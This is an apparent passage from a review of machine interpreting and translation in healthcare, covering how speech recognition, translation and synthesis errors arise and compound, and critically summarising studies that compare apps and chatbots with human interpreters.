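A perfect transcript can still lead to a wrong translation. Feinberg and colleagues give an example from a doctor's instructions about medication. "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" was translated into another language and back, and became "If you don't have a headache every morning." The doctor's instruction applied every morning, with or without a headache, but a patient who heard the second version might think the instruction applied only to people without daily headaches.

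The translation kept eight of the original nine words, including "don't." It dropped only "even" but rearranged the rest, so that "every morning" now describes the headaches instead of the treatment. In the terms used earlier, this is a distortion that began with a small omission. It also shows that a translation can keep the "not" and still change the meaning, because the meaning depends on what the "not" applies to. Feinberg and colleagues scored the error as clinically significant. They do not identify the language or say whether the app or a human interpreter produced the translation, so the example illustrates a kind of error but does not prove that the app made it.

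Another of their examples may be partly a result of translating the output back into English to check it. A doctor wanted to test for autoimmune disease, "when like the body attacks itself," and the back-translation contained the term "self-prevention." Some languages use one word for both immunity and prevention, as Swahili does with *kinga*. If the translation was into such a language, a reasonable term for "autoimmune" could have become "self-prevention" when translated back into English.

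Translation systems also handle self-corrections poorly. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 80 hesitant stretches of English telephone conversation, which people had translated into eight languages. Fillers such as "um" had no measurable effect on quality, but false starts and self-corrections lowered it by 3 to 4 points on an automatic score. When systems failed to carry over a hesitation or correction, they usually left it out. Leaving out an "um" is harmless and often helpful, but if a doctor says "take two, no, one tablet," a system that drops the correction and keeps the first number doubles the dose.

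Idiom and dialect cause subtler errors. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a patient who describes chest tightness with an idiom. The software translates it literally as "discomfort" rather than "pressure," and the doctor puts off further tests. Lopez Vera also warns that software can turn cautious advice into a firm statement, make urgent advice sound optional, or translate the same medical term differently within one visit. Software may also mistranslate words with regional meanings, such as the Cuban sense of *intoxicado*, because its training text contains few examples of regional varieties.

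Politeness creates a different problem because English often leaves out information that another language requires. Translating "you" into Spanish means choosing between the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted*, and the English sentence does not show which is right. Feinberg and colleagues note that translation software works mostly sentence by sentence, so it is poor at keeping track of politeness and of what a pronoun refers to. A pronoun error could matter more than an error in politeness, because "Stop taking it" is dangerous if the patient cannot tell which of two drugs "it" is.

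### The synthetic voice

The last stage, speech synthesis, can introduce errors even when the translation is correct. The synthesizer may mispronounce a drug name or read an abbreviation such as "mg" in a way the patient does not recognize. Quality also depends on the language. Koudounas and colleagues found that their three-stage system worked well from French and Italian into English but very poorly from English into Hindi and Korean, which have less material for training synthetic voices.

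Because a basic chain passes only text to the synthesizer, the voice cannot reflect how the speaker sounded. In an experiment by Züfle and colleagues, volunteers heard recordings, read exact transcripts, or read transcripts with the hesitations removed. They rated seven of eight emotions, including fear and sadness, as more intense in the transcripts without hesitations than in the recordings. The differences were small, a fraction of a point on a five-point scale. Still, a doctor who hears a patient's worries in a smooth artificial voice may overestimate or underestimate how worried the patient is. Human interpreters lose tone too, as the Hmong pain interviews showed. Google advertises that its speech-to-speech model keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

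Delay can cause errors. With a turn-by-turn app, both people wait while the software processes and speaks each sentence, which encourages them to shorten what they say or start talking again too early. A continuous model shortens the wait, but the patient has to listen to the translation while the clinician is still talking.

### How errors multiply

If the stages of a chain fail independently and no stage repairs another's mistakes, the overall success rate is the product of the stage success rates:

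overall success = recognition × translation × synthesis

Suppose the recognizer gets 95% of sentences right, the translator 95% and the synthesizer 99%. Then about 89% of sentences come through all three stages correctly (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.893). The combined error rate is about 11%, even though no single stage fails on more than 5% of sentences.

In real chains, errors at different stages are not independent, so the overall success rate can be higher or lower than the independence assumption predicts. A long sentence full of rare terms is hard for every stage, so the stages tend to fail on the same sentences. If the recognizer and the translator both failed on the same 5% of sentences, the overall success rate would be 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%.

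Other dependencies make the result worse than the formula predicts. According to *PiDA*, developers often train translation models on clean text, but in a chain the models receive transcripts with missing punctuation and slightly wrong words. A translator that is right on 95% of clean sentences might be right on only 88% of real transcripts, even when their flaws are too small to count as recognition errors. This would lower the overall rate to about 83%.

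A later stage can also correct an earlier stage's errors, for example when a language model works out from context that "high per tension" means hypertension. In the *VākQA* test, replacing correct text with the recognizer's transcripts made the answers worse for 11.9% of questions but better for 4.8%. Züfle and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher with automatic transcripts than with human ones in all eight languages, while the open models generally did better with human transcripts. Separate scores for recognition and translation therefore cannot give the error rate of a whole product, which has to be measured by testing the complete chain.

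A speech-to-speech model has no separate stages across which errors can compound, but this also makes its errors harder to trace. In a system with separate stages, the translator works from the transcript on the screen, so a doctor who sees a wrong number there, such as "116", knows that the error came from speech recognition. Google's live model can also supply transcripts, but it translates directly from the sound, so a correct transcript does not guarantee a correct translation.

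The instructions developers give can also affect how well models that work from sound perform. In Züfle's test, Gemini scored 16 out of 100 for translating English speech into Hindi with a standard instruction, and its score rose by almost 39 points when it was told to preserve hesitations. Two products built on the same model could therefore perform very differently.

### Why fluent output hides errors

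Translation models learn to produce text that people would plausibly write in the target language, so they tend to write grammatical sentences even when the input is garbled. A person struggling with a language gives warnings, such as broken grammar, hesitation or a puzzled look, but a speech synthesizer reads wrong sentences as smoothly as right ones. "If you don't have a headache every morning" is ordinary English, with nothing to suggest that the doctor said something else.

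Lopez Vera calls this the "confidence illusion" and points out that human interpreters can say they are unsure or ask for clarification, as the professional interpreters in the California clinic recordings often did. Software can estimate how reliable a translation is, but the listener isn't told when a translation may be unreliable unless the designers have added a warning.

A more natural voice may make a wrong translation more convincing. A speech-to-speech model that copies intonation could state a wrong dose in the doctor's reassuring tone. Koudounas and colleagues found that software ratings of how natural a voice sounds had little or no relationship with listeners' judgments of the translations, and sometimes a negative one, so a natural-sounding voice is not evidence that the words are right.

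### Lower-resource languages and the patient's own speech

The shortage of training material for lower-resource languages weakens the recognizer, the translator and the synthesizer. Some languages are not supported at all. Google Cloud's list of languages for its live model includes Amharic, Burmese and Swahili but not Somali, Haitian Creole or Hmong. The list does not show how well the model handles the languages it includes.

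The patient's speech is probably harder for the machine to interpret than the doctor's. Doctors who use these tools in the United States speak English, which has more training data than any other language, and they can learn to hold the phone close and use short sentences. The patient may be in pain, short of breath or missing teeth, may speak a regional dialect, and may mix in English words. In tests by Papi and colleagues on mixed-language recordings, the best speech LLM scored 94 out of 100 and the best chains scored 90, so the choice of design may matter more for the patient's speech than for the doctor's.

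Studies differ on whether machines make more errors translating into English or out of it. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review that found more errors in translation into English, as well as in longer discussions and non-European languages. Züfle and colleagues found that every system they tested in both directions scored higher into English, but those systems translated into English from written text, because the researchers had no recordings in the other eight languages. Recognizing what the patient said may therefore be harder than producing good English.

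Feinberg and colleagues tested the app only on the doctors' side of the conversation, and under easier conditions than in a clinic. A researcher read the doctors' words aloud into the phone, so the app didn't have to process the sound of the actual visits. The human interpreters worked from the original recordings.

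## Measured accuracy of machine interpreting in spoken consultations

Only a few research teams have scored an interpreting app's output on clinical speech. Their results range from a clinically significant error in one in three segments to scores nearly equal to those of certified interpreters. The teams tested different languages and kinds of speech, so much of that range probably doesn't reflect differences in app quality.

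### Doctors' real words in six languages

Feinberg and colleagues came closest to testing the way doctors talk. They took 14 excerpts from recorded outpatient visits, in which doctors explained diagnoses, planned treatment or gave advice, and kept the "ums" and unfinished sentences. In early 2026 they ran each excerpt through Google Translate's voice mode in six languages and had one qualified interpreter per language interpret the same recordings. After back-translation, two researchers marked the errors in the 168 translations. A clinician with 25 years of practice then decided which errors mattered, without knowing the language or whether a translation came from the app.

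The clinician found clinically significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 segments (33.3%) and 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). The table shows how many of the 14 segments in each language had such errors.

| Language | App, clinically wrong | Interpreter, clinically wrong | App, linguistically wrong | Interpreter, linguistically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
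| Amharic | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| All six | 28 of 84 | 4 of 84 | 28 of 84 | 17 of 84 |

The segments averaged 78.5 words, so the app produced about one clinically wrong segment for every 235 words, or roughly a minute and a half of ordinary speech. The interpreters produced one for every 1,650 words.

The app got 43% of segments clinically wrong in the four languages that Feinberg and colleagues classed as less common, and 14% in Spanish and Vietnamese. In Spanish and Vietnamese, the app got 4 of 28 segments wrong and the interpreters got 1 wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Fourteen segments per language are also too few to estimate the error rate for any single language precisely. Eight wrong out of 14 in Burmese is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 82%, and the Spanish interpreter's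 perfect score with a true error rate as high as 23%.

The interpreters' error rate depends heavily on one person. The Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four clinically significant errors and made linguistic errors in more segments than the app did. Without Amharic, the interpreters' rate of clinically significant errors falls to 1.4%, while the app's hardly changes, at 34%. Feinberg and colleagues caution that the Amharic result could reflect the interpreter's skill, a shortage of local interpreters, the reviewers' judgment or the back-translation.

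### Problems with the six-language test

Some features of the test favored the app. Its input was a researcher's steady reading rather than the doctors' own speech, and the interpreters it was compared with had short training and no national certification. The gap might be wider in a noisy clinic and against certified interpreters.

Other features of the test worked against the app. The researcher read segments of up to 140 words without a break, and read each only once per language. A doctor using the app in a clinic could speak in shorter turns, look at the transcript and try again. The interpreters were also at a disadvantage, because they couldn't ask the doctor what a phrase meant, as they usually can.

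The scoring could have biased the result in either direction. After a joint trial on 20 segments, one researcher appears to have scored the app's segments and the other the interpreters'. If one was stricter, that would have biased the comparison. It would also have affected the clinical ratings, because the clinician reviewed only the segments that the researchers had marked as wrong. The two researchers agreed well in the trial (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the trial covered only 12% of the sample.

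The researchers probably graded each segment as correct, partially wrong or totally wrong, and counted only the totally wrong ones in the linguistic columns. This would explain why the Burmese and Swahili rows show more clinical errors than linguistic errors (8 against 4 for Burmese), even though the clinician saw only segments that already contained a linguistic error. It also fits the statement by Feinberg and colleagues that nearly half of all incorrect translations had implications for care. The 32 clinically significant errors are 71% of the 45 segments in the linguistic columns, so for them to be nearly half of all incorrect segments, the columns must leave out 20 or more.

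The coding guide defined "partially wrong" as an error that did not fundamentally alter the clinical meaning. If the explanation above is right, the clinician judged at least four Burmese and two Swahili segments with such errors to be clinically wrong. The researchers and the clinician therefore disagreed about severity, and the 33.3% is based on the clinician's judgment alone.

The paper's abstract and results section also give different test statistics. The abstract gives 45.07 for clinically significant errors and 19.78 for linguistic errors, while the results section gives 24.00 and 7.12. The test, McNemar's, uses only the segments on which the app and the interpreter differed. It squares the difference between the number that only the app got wrong and the number that only the interpreter got wrong, then divides by the sum of the two numbers. The app made 28 clinically significant errors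 and the interpreter made 4, so the statistic is highest if the app also got those 4 segments wrong. That leaves 24 segments that only the app got wrong and none that only the interpreter got wrong, which gives 24² ÷ 24, or 24.00. The 45.07 must therefore be a mistake.

The larger figures come from the March 2026 preprint of *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026). Entering the 56 segments that the app got right and the 4 or 17 that the interpreters got wrong reproduces both figures, with a standard correction in one case, but those are the wrong inputs for this test. The team evidently corrected the results section before the journal published the paper but left the old figures in the abstract.

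The main finding holds after correction, because the difference in clinically significant errors is still far too large to be due to chance. The corrected figure also implies that the app failed on every segment where an interpreter made a clinically significant error. The preprint's smaller claims were that the app made significantly more linguistic errors in Spanish and Vietnamese, and also in the four less common languages. With the right inputs, neither difference is statistically significant, although the second is borderline (p = 0.052). Even the corrected tests somewhat overstate the significance of the differences, because they treat the 84 segments as independent when the same 14 recur in all six languages. For example, one badly phrased explanation by a doctor could produce six errors.

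### An app built for the clinic, tested on scripted visits

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for a machine. UTHealth Houston, the researchers' own institution, built the LingualAI app for medical conversations. It works like the chains described earlier, except that software also cleans up the transcript before translation, using the dialogue so far and a medical vocabulary.

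Two pairs of native English and Spanish speakers acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat visits, with 33 lines of dialogue between doctor and patient. The app and two certified medical interpreters translated all the doctor's lines into Spanish and all the patient's lines into English. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the audio clips on 12 qualities, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which came from the interpreters. Singh and colleagues set a noninferiority margin of 0.30 points, which the table compares with the upper limit of each confidence interval.

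| Quality | Average shortfall against interpreters | Upper limit | Within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | no |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | no |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | no |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | no |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | no |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | no |
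| Intonation and rhythm | 0.59 | 0.81 | no |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | no |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | no |

Raters judged the app close to the interpreters in meaning but much less fluent. For meaning, they scored the app and the interpreter equally in 65% of comparisons, preferred the interpreter in 22% and preferred the app in 13%. For fluency, they preferred the interpreter in two out of three comparisons. They complained of the app's monotone voice and of pauses in odd places, for example in a question about budesonide rinses.

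Whether the app passed its main test depends on whether clarity counts as a primary measure. The abstract of the preprint, also titled *Evaluating LingualAI*, has two primary measures, terminology and meaning, and groups clarity with the voice measures. The app passed both primary measures. The journal version's results section treats clarity as a third primary measure, which the app failed, but its methods section keeps the preprint's grouping. Making clarity a primary measure was reasonable, because a patient who cannot make out a correct sentence is no better off than one who hears a wrong one.

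The ratings are not very reliable. Agreement among raters was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clinicians had no joint training and were volunteering their time, and their number fell from eight for the first scenario to four for the third. Many of them may also have recognized the synthetic voice. Singh and colleagues argue that this could only have lowered the app's ratings, which makes its pass on meaning a cautious estimate. That is plausible, but it doesn't account for how easy the material was. The actors read clean scripts in their native languages, and Spanish is one of the best-supported languages for software.

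A more serious limitation is that Singh and colleagues reported average scores and did not count the errors that could affect care. If the app had matched the interpreters on 29 of 30 lines and dropped from 5 to 1 on the other, its average score for meaning would have fallen by 0.13, the shortfall they measured. Many small losses and one dangerous mistranslation could therefore produce the same average.

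LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each message. People usually leave less than a second between turns, although Singh and colleagues describe the delay as within a typical conversational pause. Over the 33 lines of the three scripts, the delays would total more than five minutes.

### Translating the patient's words into English

Doctors who use an app also rely on it to interpret the patient's answers, which Feinberg and colleagues did not test. Lee, Khoong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication*, found that apps did much worse with patients' speech than with staff's. In February 2021 they played recordings of short, plain phrases from before and after surgery into apps from Google, Apple and Microsoft. They used 105 phrases for staff in English and 105 for patients in Spanish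 and Mandarin. Bilingual raters scored each result on accuracy, fluency, meaning and clinical risk, and 16 points out of 20 counted as acceptable.

The apps translated 68% to 84% of phrases acceptably from English into Spanish, and 62% to 76% from English into Mandarin. From either language into English, every app translated between 36% and 41% acceptably. One patient's question about needing a blood transfusion during surgery came out as "During the operation, I was not mathematically." In translating from English, an app turned "IV fluids" into ivy fluids. The professional interpreters scored 100% in both directions. Interpreters make many errors in real visits, so their perfect score mostly reflects how easy the phrases were for a person.

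These apps are almost six years out of date, and an unacceptable score could mean either clumsy grammar or a dangerous error. *Machine or Human?* (2017), an even older study, tested only three spoken sentences from a diabetes pamphlet. The app iTranslate handled simple sentences but made more errors as they became more complicated.

LingualAI did much better with patients' speech. Its terminology and meaning stayed within the margin in both directions, although its shortfalls in vocabulary and cultural appropriateness were mainly in the patient's lines. Software has improved since 2021, but Singh and colleagues also used a different kind of app, different scripts and a different scale, so it is unclear from the two studies how much of the gain is due to better software.

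*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* used transcripts of 20 real heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan between December 2024 and November 2025. The transcripts include the words of doctors, patients, relatives and staff, with their repetitions and fragments. The researchers translated everything into Japanese, including what the patients said. No Japanese-speaking patient took part, so the study measures how software handles spontaneous Chinese but does not show whether a Japanese patient would have understood the doctor.

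Only one of the three systems, UD Talk, was tested on speech. This Japanese captioning app, which relies mainly on Google's translation technology, was used while a research assistant read the transcripts aloud. The team typed the same transcripts into Google Translate and ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and told ChatGPT who was speaking and in which clinic. Eight medical interpreters rated accuracy from 0 to 5. The median rating was 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk.

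In one example, a relative said that the patient's kidney numbers were very bad. The Chinese word for "index," in the sense of a test value, begins with the character for "finger," and both Google Translate and UD Talk referred to the kidney's index finger. ChatGPT correctly gave "kidney function values." Google Translate and UD Talk also translated another patient's "foggy head" as "swollen head."

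The scores exaggerate how badly Google Translate and UD Talk do in general. An investigator chose 40 of the 2,450 exchanges for rating and left out any on which all three systems gave identical translations, which would have removed many of the easy ones. The study also had no human interpreter for comparison. Google Translate and UD Talk gave identical output for 87% of all exchanges, so speech recognition added few new problems when a trained assistant read clearly. The study therefore provides much more evidence about translating conversational Chinese than about recognizing it when a breathless patient speaks.

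The same paper reports its satisfaction scores inconsistently. According to the text, 14 Japanese lay raters were most satisfied with ChatGPT, with a median of 5, but the table lists 5 for UD Talk and 2 for ChatGPT. The table's columns are probably in the wrong order, since 10 of the 14 raters recommended ChatGPT and hardly any preferred UD Talk.

### When speakers can see the transcript and try again

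In Feinberg's and Lee's tests, the app had one chance at each segment. In practice, speakers can read the phone's transcript of their speech and repeat themselves. Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) included this step in a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, reported in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*.

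Between February and April 2023, researchers acted out the same emergency visit in five languages. The patient was a child with a fever and a respiratory infection. A professional interpreter played the parent, and a clinician fluent in the parent's language played an English-speaking doctor. They spoke through Google Translate's conversation mode, which shows each utterance's transcript and translation. If the transcript was wrong, the speaker repeated the sentence up to twice. The dialogue had 109 paragraphs.

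| Language | Right at first attempt | Right after repeats | Error seen in the transcript but not fixed | Error not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.1% | 93.6% | 3 paragraphs | 4 paragraphs |
| French | 86.2% | 95.4% | 3 | 2 |
| Urdu | 79.8% | 83.5% | 7 | 11 |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 94.5% | 1 | 5 |
| Mandarin | 84.4% | 87.2% | 2 | 12 |

Repeating helped most in Spanish, where the app had mostly misheard the speaker. It helped little in Urdu and Mandarin, where more of the errors came from translating a correct transcript. An Urdu-speaking parent said that the child would normally have used two or three more diapers, and the doctor heard "between one and 2000 diapers," although the app had transcribed the Urdu correctly. In French, the app rendered a sentence meaning that the boy was very congested as "he is really pissed off," and in three languages it rendered congestion as a traffic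 jam.

Absurd errors like these probably do little harm, because the listener knows that something has gone wrong. Other errors were more believable. In Mandarin, "four" and "ten" could be confused when the speaker had a Taiwanese accent. In Urdu and Mandarin, a question about whether a child was drinking was translated as a question about alcohol. A fever's temperature was translated correctly from Urdu only if the parent said the number in English.

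Brandenberger and colleagues call the performance strong and conclude that the app can support communication in specific non-critical cases. Their percentages look less reassuring over a whole visit, because 5 to 18 of the 109 paragraphs, depending on the language, were still wrong after the repeats. The team did not grade the errors by clinical significance, so some of them may have been harmless.

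The app also did worse on medical vocabulary in most of the languages. In Urdu it misinterpreted half of the 20 paragraphs that contained medical terms, compared with 14% of the paragraphs in everyday language. The figures for Mandarin were 30% and 14%, and there was no difference in French. Like Lee and colleagues, the Toronto team found that the app was more accurate when interpreting from English than into English. Its accuracy also depended on standard pronunciation, and it worked well with mainland Mandarin and formal Arabic but not with regional varieties.

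The study tested each language with one pair of speakers and one scenario. The team had picked Google Translate because it did best in an initial screening of three products. The speakers knew both languages and got better at using the app during the session. Parents with a sick child and no practice would probably get worse results.

### Live visits and newer devices

Hudelson and Chappuis (2024), in *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, tested machine translation in real appointments at the Geneva University Hospitals. Fourteen health workers, who normally had access to interpreters, used it in 60 consultations, avoiding emotional conversations and discussions of consent. They used a handheld translator called Pocketalk in four consultations, all of which went so badly that the team dropped the device. In 52 of the others, they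 used the voice mode of Microsoft Translator, across 13 languages.

Nobody scored the translations, so the study has no error rate, only the health workers' own impressions. They reported achieving their goals in 94% of visits in European languages and 61% of visits in other languages, such as Arabic, Tamil and Turkish. They felt they had understood the patient well enough in 88% of the European-language visits and 39% of the others. In those other visits, they more often felt that the patient had understood them (56%), which fits the pattern of apps handling the clinician's speech better than the patient's.

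The researchers also observed 15 visits to see what kinds of speech caused trouble. Microsoft Translator turned "You don't have hypertension?", a question only by its intonation, into a statement. It ran "one, two, three" together as 123. It had trouble with North African Arabic and with a Spanish speaker who used the French word for "appointment." In two visits, both with patients who could not read, the staff switched to an interpreter. Such patients cannot check the transcript by reading it, a step that corrected many sentences in Toronto.

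*Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology* (2026) compared the newest devices in these studies, AirPods and Meta's smart glasses, in nose and sinus care. Both scored highly, but both made clinically significant errors. They handled "chronic rhinosinusitis" and "Eliquis" correctly but had trouble with "labetalol," a blood pressure drug, and one turned "liver disease" into "liberty disease." In the most severe error, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction. Visits were 14% to 32% shorter with the devices than with a human interpreter.

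LingualAI's results could also include a reversed instruction despite high average scores. Research with patients on newer tools has also looked at questions other than accuracy. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026), for example, examines how Spanish-speaking surgical patients view AI and video interpreting. None of these teams reports testing the speech-to-speech models that Google and OpenAI now offer, so the error rates above may be too high for current products in well-supported languages. Nobody has shown how much the newer models narrow the gap in Burmese or Swahili.

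### The speech results side by side

Percentages in different rows cannot be compared because the units differ. The rows for Feinberg and colleagues count failures, and the other percentages count successes.

| Study | System and date of test | Languages | Direction | Unit and measure | Machine | Human interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Google Translate voice mode, early 2026 | Spanish, Vietnamese | From English | Segment of about 78 words with a clinically significant error | 14% | 4% |
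| Feinberg and colleagues | Google Translate voice mode, early 2026 | Amharic, Arabic, Burmese, Swahili | From English | Segment of about 78 words with a clinically significant error | 43% | 5% |
| Singh and colleagues | LingualAI, published May 2026 | Spanish | Both | Line of script, average score for meaning out of 5 | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* | UD Talk (speech); Google Translate and GPT-4o (typed transcripts), April to September 2025 | Chinese, Japanese | Chinese to Japanese | Selected exchange, median accuracy out of 5 | UD Talk 2, Google Translate 2, GPT-4o 5 | Not tested |
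| Brandenberger and colleagues | Google Translate conversation mode, February to April 2023 | Spanish, French, Urdu, Arabic, Mandarin | Both | Paragraph correct after up to two repeats | 83.5% (Urdu) to 95.4% (French) | Not tested |
| Hudelson and Chappuis | Microsoft Translator voice mode, published February 2024 | 13 languages | Both | Live visit in which, by the health worker's account, both sides understood each other | 65% | Not tested |
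| Lee and colleagues | Google, Apple and Microsoft apps, February 2021 | Spanish, Mandarin | From English | Short phrase with an acceptable score | 62% to 84% | 100% |
| Lee and colleagues | Google, Apple and Microsoft apps, February 2021 | Spanish, Mandarin | Into English | Short phrase with an acceptable score | 36% to 41% | 100% |

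## Measured accuracy of machine translation in written instructions and consent forms

Researchers have tested machine translation of written material for patients far more often than machine interpreting of speech. Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*, found 19 studies of off-the-shelf tools, 12 of them published in 2024 or 2025. All 19 tested translation from English into other languages, so they don't measure how accurately the tools translate what patients tell clinicians.

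Much of this research concerns discharge instructions, which tell patients their doses, their follow-up plans and the symptoms that should bring them back. In a 2019 study summarized by Elliott and colleagues, Khoong and colleagues found that Google Translate correctly translated 92% of sentences from emergency discharge instructions into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked volunteer native speakers to check translations of 20 common phrases in seven languages. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.

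### Discharge instructions at Seattle Children's Hospital

Martos and colleagues compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital gave to families between May 2023 and May 2024. The sets ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and the researchers divided them into 148 sections. About four in five sets consisted of stock paragraphs that clinicians insert for common conditions. The professionals and the software each translated every set from English into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

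Two other professional translators per language scored the translations without knowing which came from the machine. They practiced together on six sets and then divided the work. The same person scored both versions of each instruction, so a strict rater was equally strict with the machine and the human. They rated the severity of errors, with scores of 1 to 3 counted as clinically impactful, and scored each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (whether the information was complete and accurate) and meaning.

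| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets with at least one such error, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97.1% | 32.4% |

The machine translations into Somali had an average severity score of 2.43, between "impairs care" and "delays care," and only one of the 34 sets had no clinically impactful error. Professional translations also contained serious errors. Even if a hospital had paid for professional translation of every sheet, most Chinese-speaking families would still have received at least one error that could delay care, by these raters' standards.

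The average scores show the same pattern. In Spanish, machine translation met the noninferiority margin of 0.2 points on severity (a shortfall of 0.03 points) and adequacy (0.08). It narrowly missed the margin on meaning, where the shortfall was also 0.08 but the confidence interval reached exactly 0.20, and clearly missed it on fluency, with a shortfall of 0.38. In the other three languages it missed the margin on all four scores, and in Somali it trailed by 1.7 to 2.1 points on a scale with a four-point range.

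The raters could account for some of the gap. Martos and colleagues warn that translators may have recognized the machine's style despite the blinding, which could have lowered its scores. Each language also had only two raters, so differences between languages may partly reflect differences between raters. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as 92% versus 13%.

### Why "no difference" in Spanish does not mean equal

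Martos and colleagues report a clinically impactful error in 8 of 34 machine-translated sets of Spanish instructions and in 4 professionally translated sets, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .22).

The team used the McNemar test, as Feinberg and colleagues did, which counts only the sets where one translation had a clinically impactful error and the other did not. The published P value fits a split in which five sets had such an error only in the machine's version and one had it only in the professional's, so the result depends on six sets. With so few, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 percentage points in the machine's favor to about 25 points against it. A hospital could not rule out that switching to the machine would give a faulty sheet to one more Spanish-speaking family in every four. By a standard formula, a study would need roughly 100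 sets for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed.

The machine and professional translations each had ten faulty sections, but the machine's were spread over eight sets and the professionals' over four. The number of faulty sets matters more to families, because each family receives a whole set, but it does not account for differences in length between sets. The machine seems to have been close to the professionals in Spanish, but 34 sets are too few to show whether it was as good.

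### Translation programs and chatbots

Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation model, trained specifically to translate. The hospital chose it over a large language model, the general-purpose kind of system behind ChatGPT, more out of caution than on the strength of evidence. Its language staff preferred Azure after trying both on only two sets of instructions per language, and its informatics leaders worried that a large language model might invent content.

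Elliott and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Rao and colleagues of translated sheets for children recovering from urological surgery. ChatGPT 3.5 replaced some of the Vietnamese and Russian text with made-up information, which Google Translate never did. ChatGPT got 24% of Vietnamese sentences wrong, compared with 11% for Google Translate, but only 4% of Spanish sentences, compared with 18% for Google Translate.

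The hospital also tried to improve its translation model with its own professionally translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). In a small blinded comparison, bilingual staff found that only the Vietnamese output improved. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, where improvement was most needed.

Newer chatbots have done better than ChatGPT 3.5. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on 316 sentences from 50 real sets of emergency discharge instructions. Professional translators back-translated the output, and physicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and whether any mistake could cause clinically significant harm. The study did not compare the output with professional translations. The table shows the share of the 50 sets with at least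 one problem.

| Language | Inaccuracy, ChatGPT-4 | Inaccuracy, Google Translate | Potential harm, ChatGPT-4 | Potential harm, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16% | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| Chinese | 24% | 56% | 4% | 6% |
| Russian | 56% | 66% | 6% | 6% |

Both tools translated at least 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences correctly, which is compatible with a 56% chance of a flawed set of instructions because a set averaged about six sentences. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024), which appears to be an early report from the same project, gives Google Translate's per-sentence accuracy in Chinese as 89.5%. At that rate, about half of all six-sentence sets would contain at least one error if errors fell at random. Google Translate's errors clustered in sentences with faulty grammar and in return precautions, which are among the worst places for a mistake.

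The 0% rate of harmful errors for ChatGPT-4 in Spanish should be read as cautiously as the tie in Seattle, because finding none in 50 sets is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, also found that ChatGPT-4 performed best, in tests from September 2024. Emergency physicians wrote four short instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated them from English into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one hospital translator per language scored the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones, often because abbreviations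 were mistranslated or left unexplained. No potential harm was flagged in ChatGPT-4's translations or in any of the Vietnamese ones. However, twelve translations without a flagged harm are weak evidence that ChatGPT-4 is safe, because a tool that failed on one instruction in five would still have about a 7% chance of that result. The study had no professional translations for comparison.

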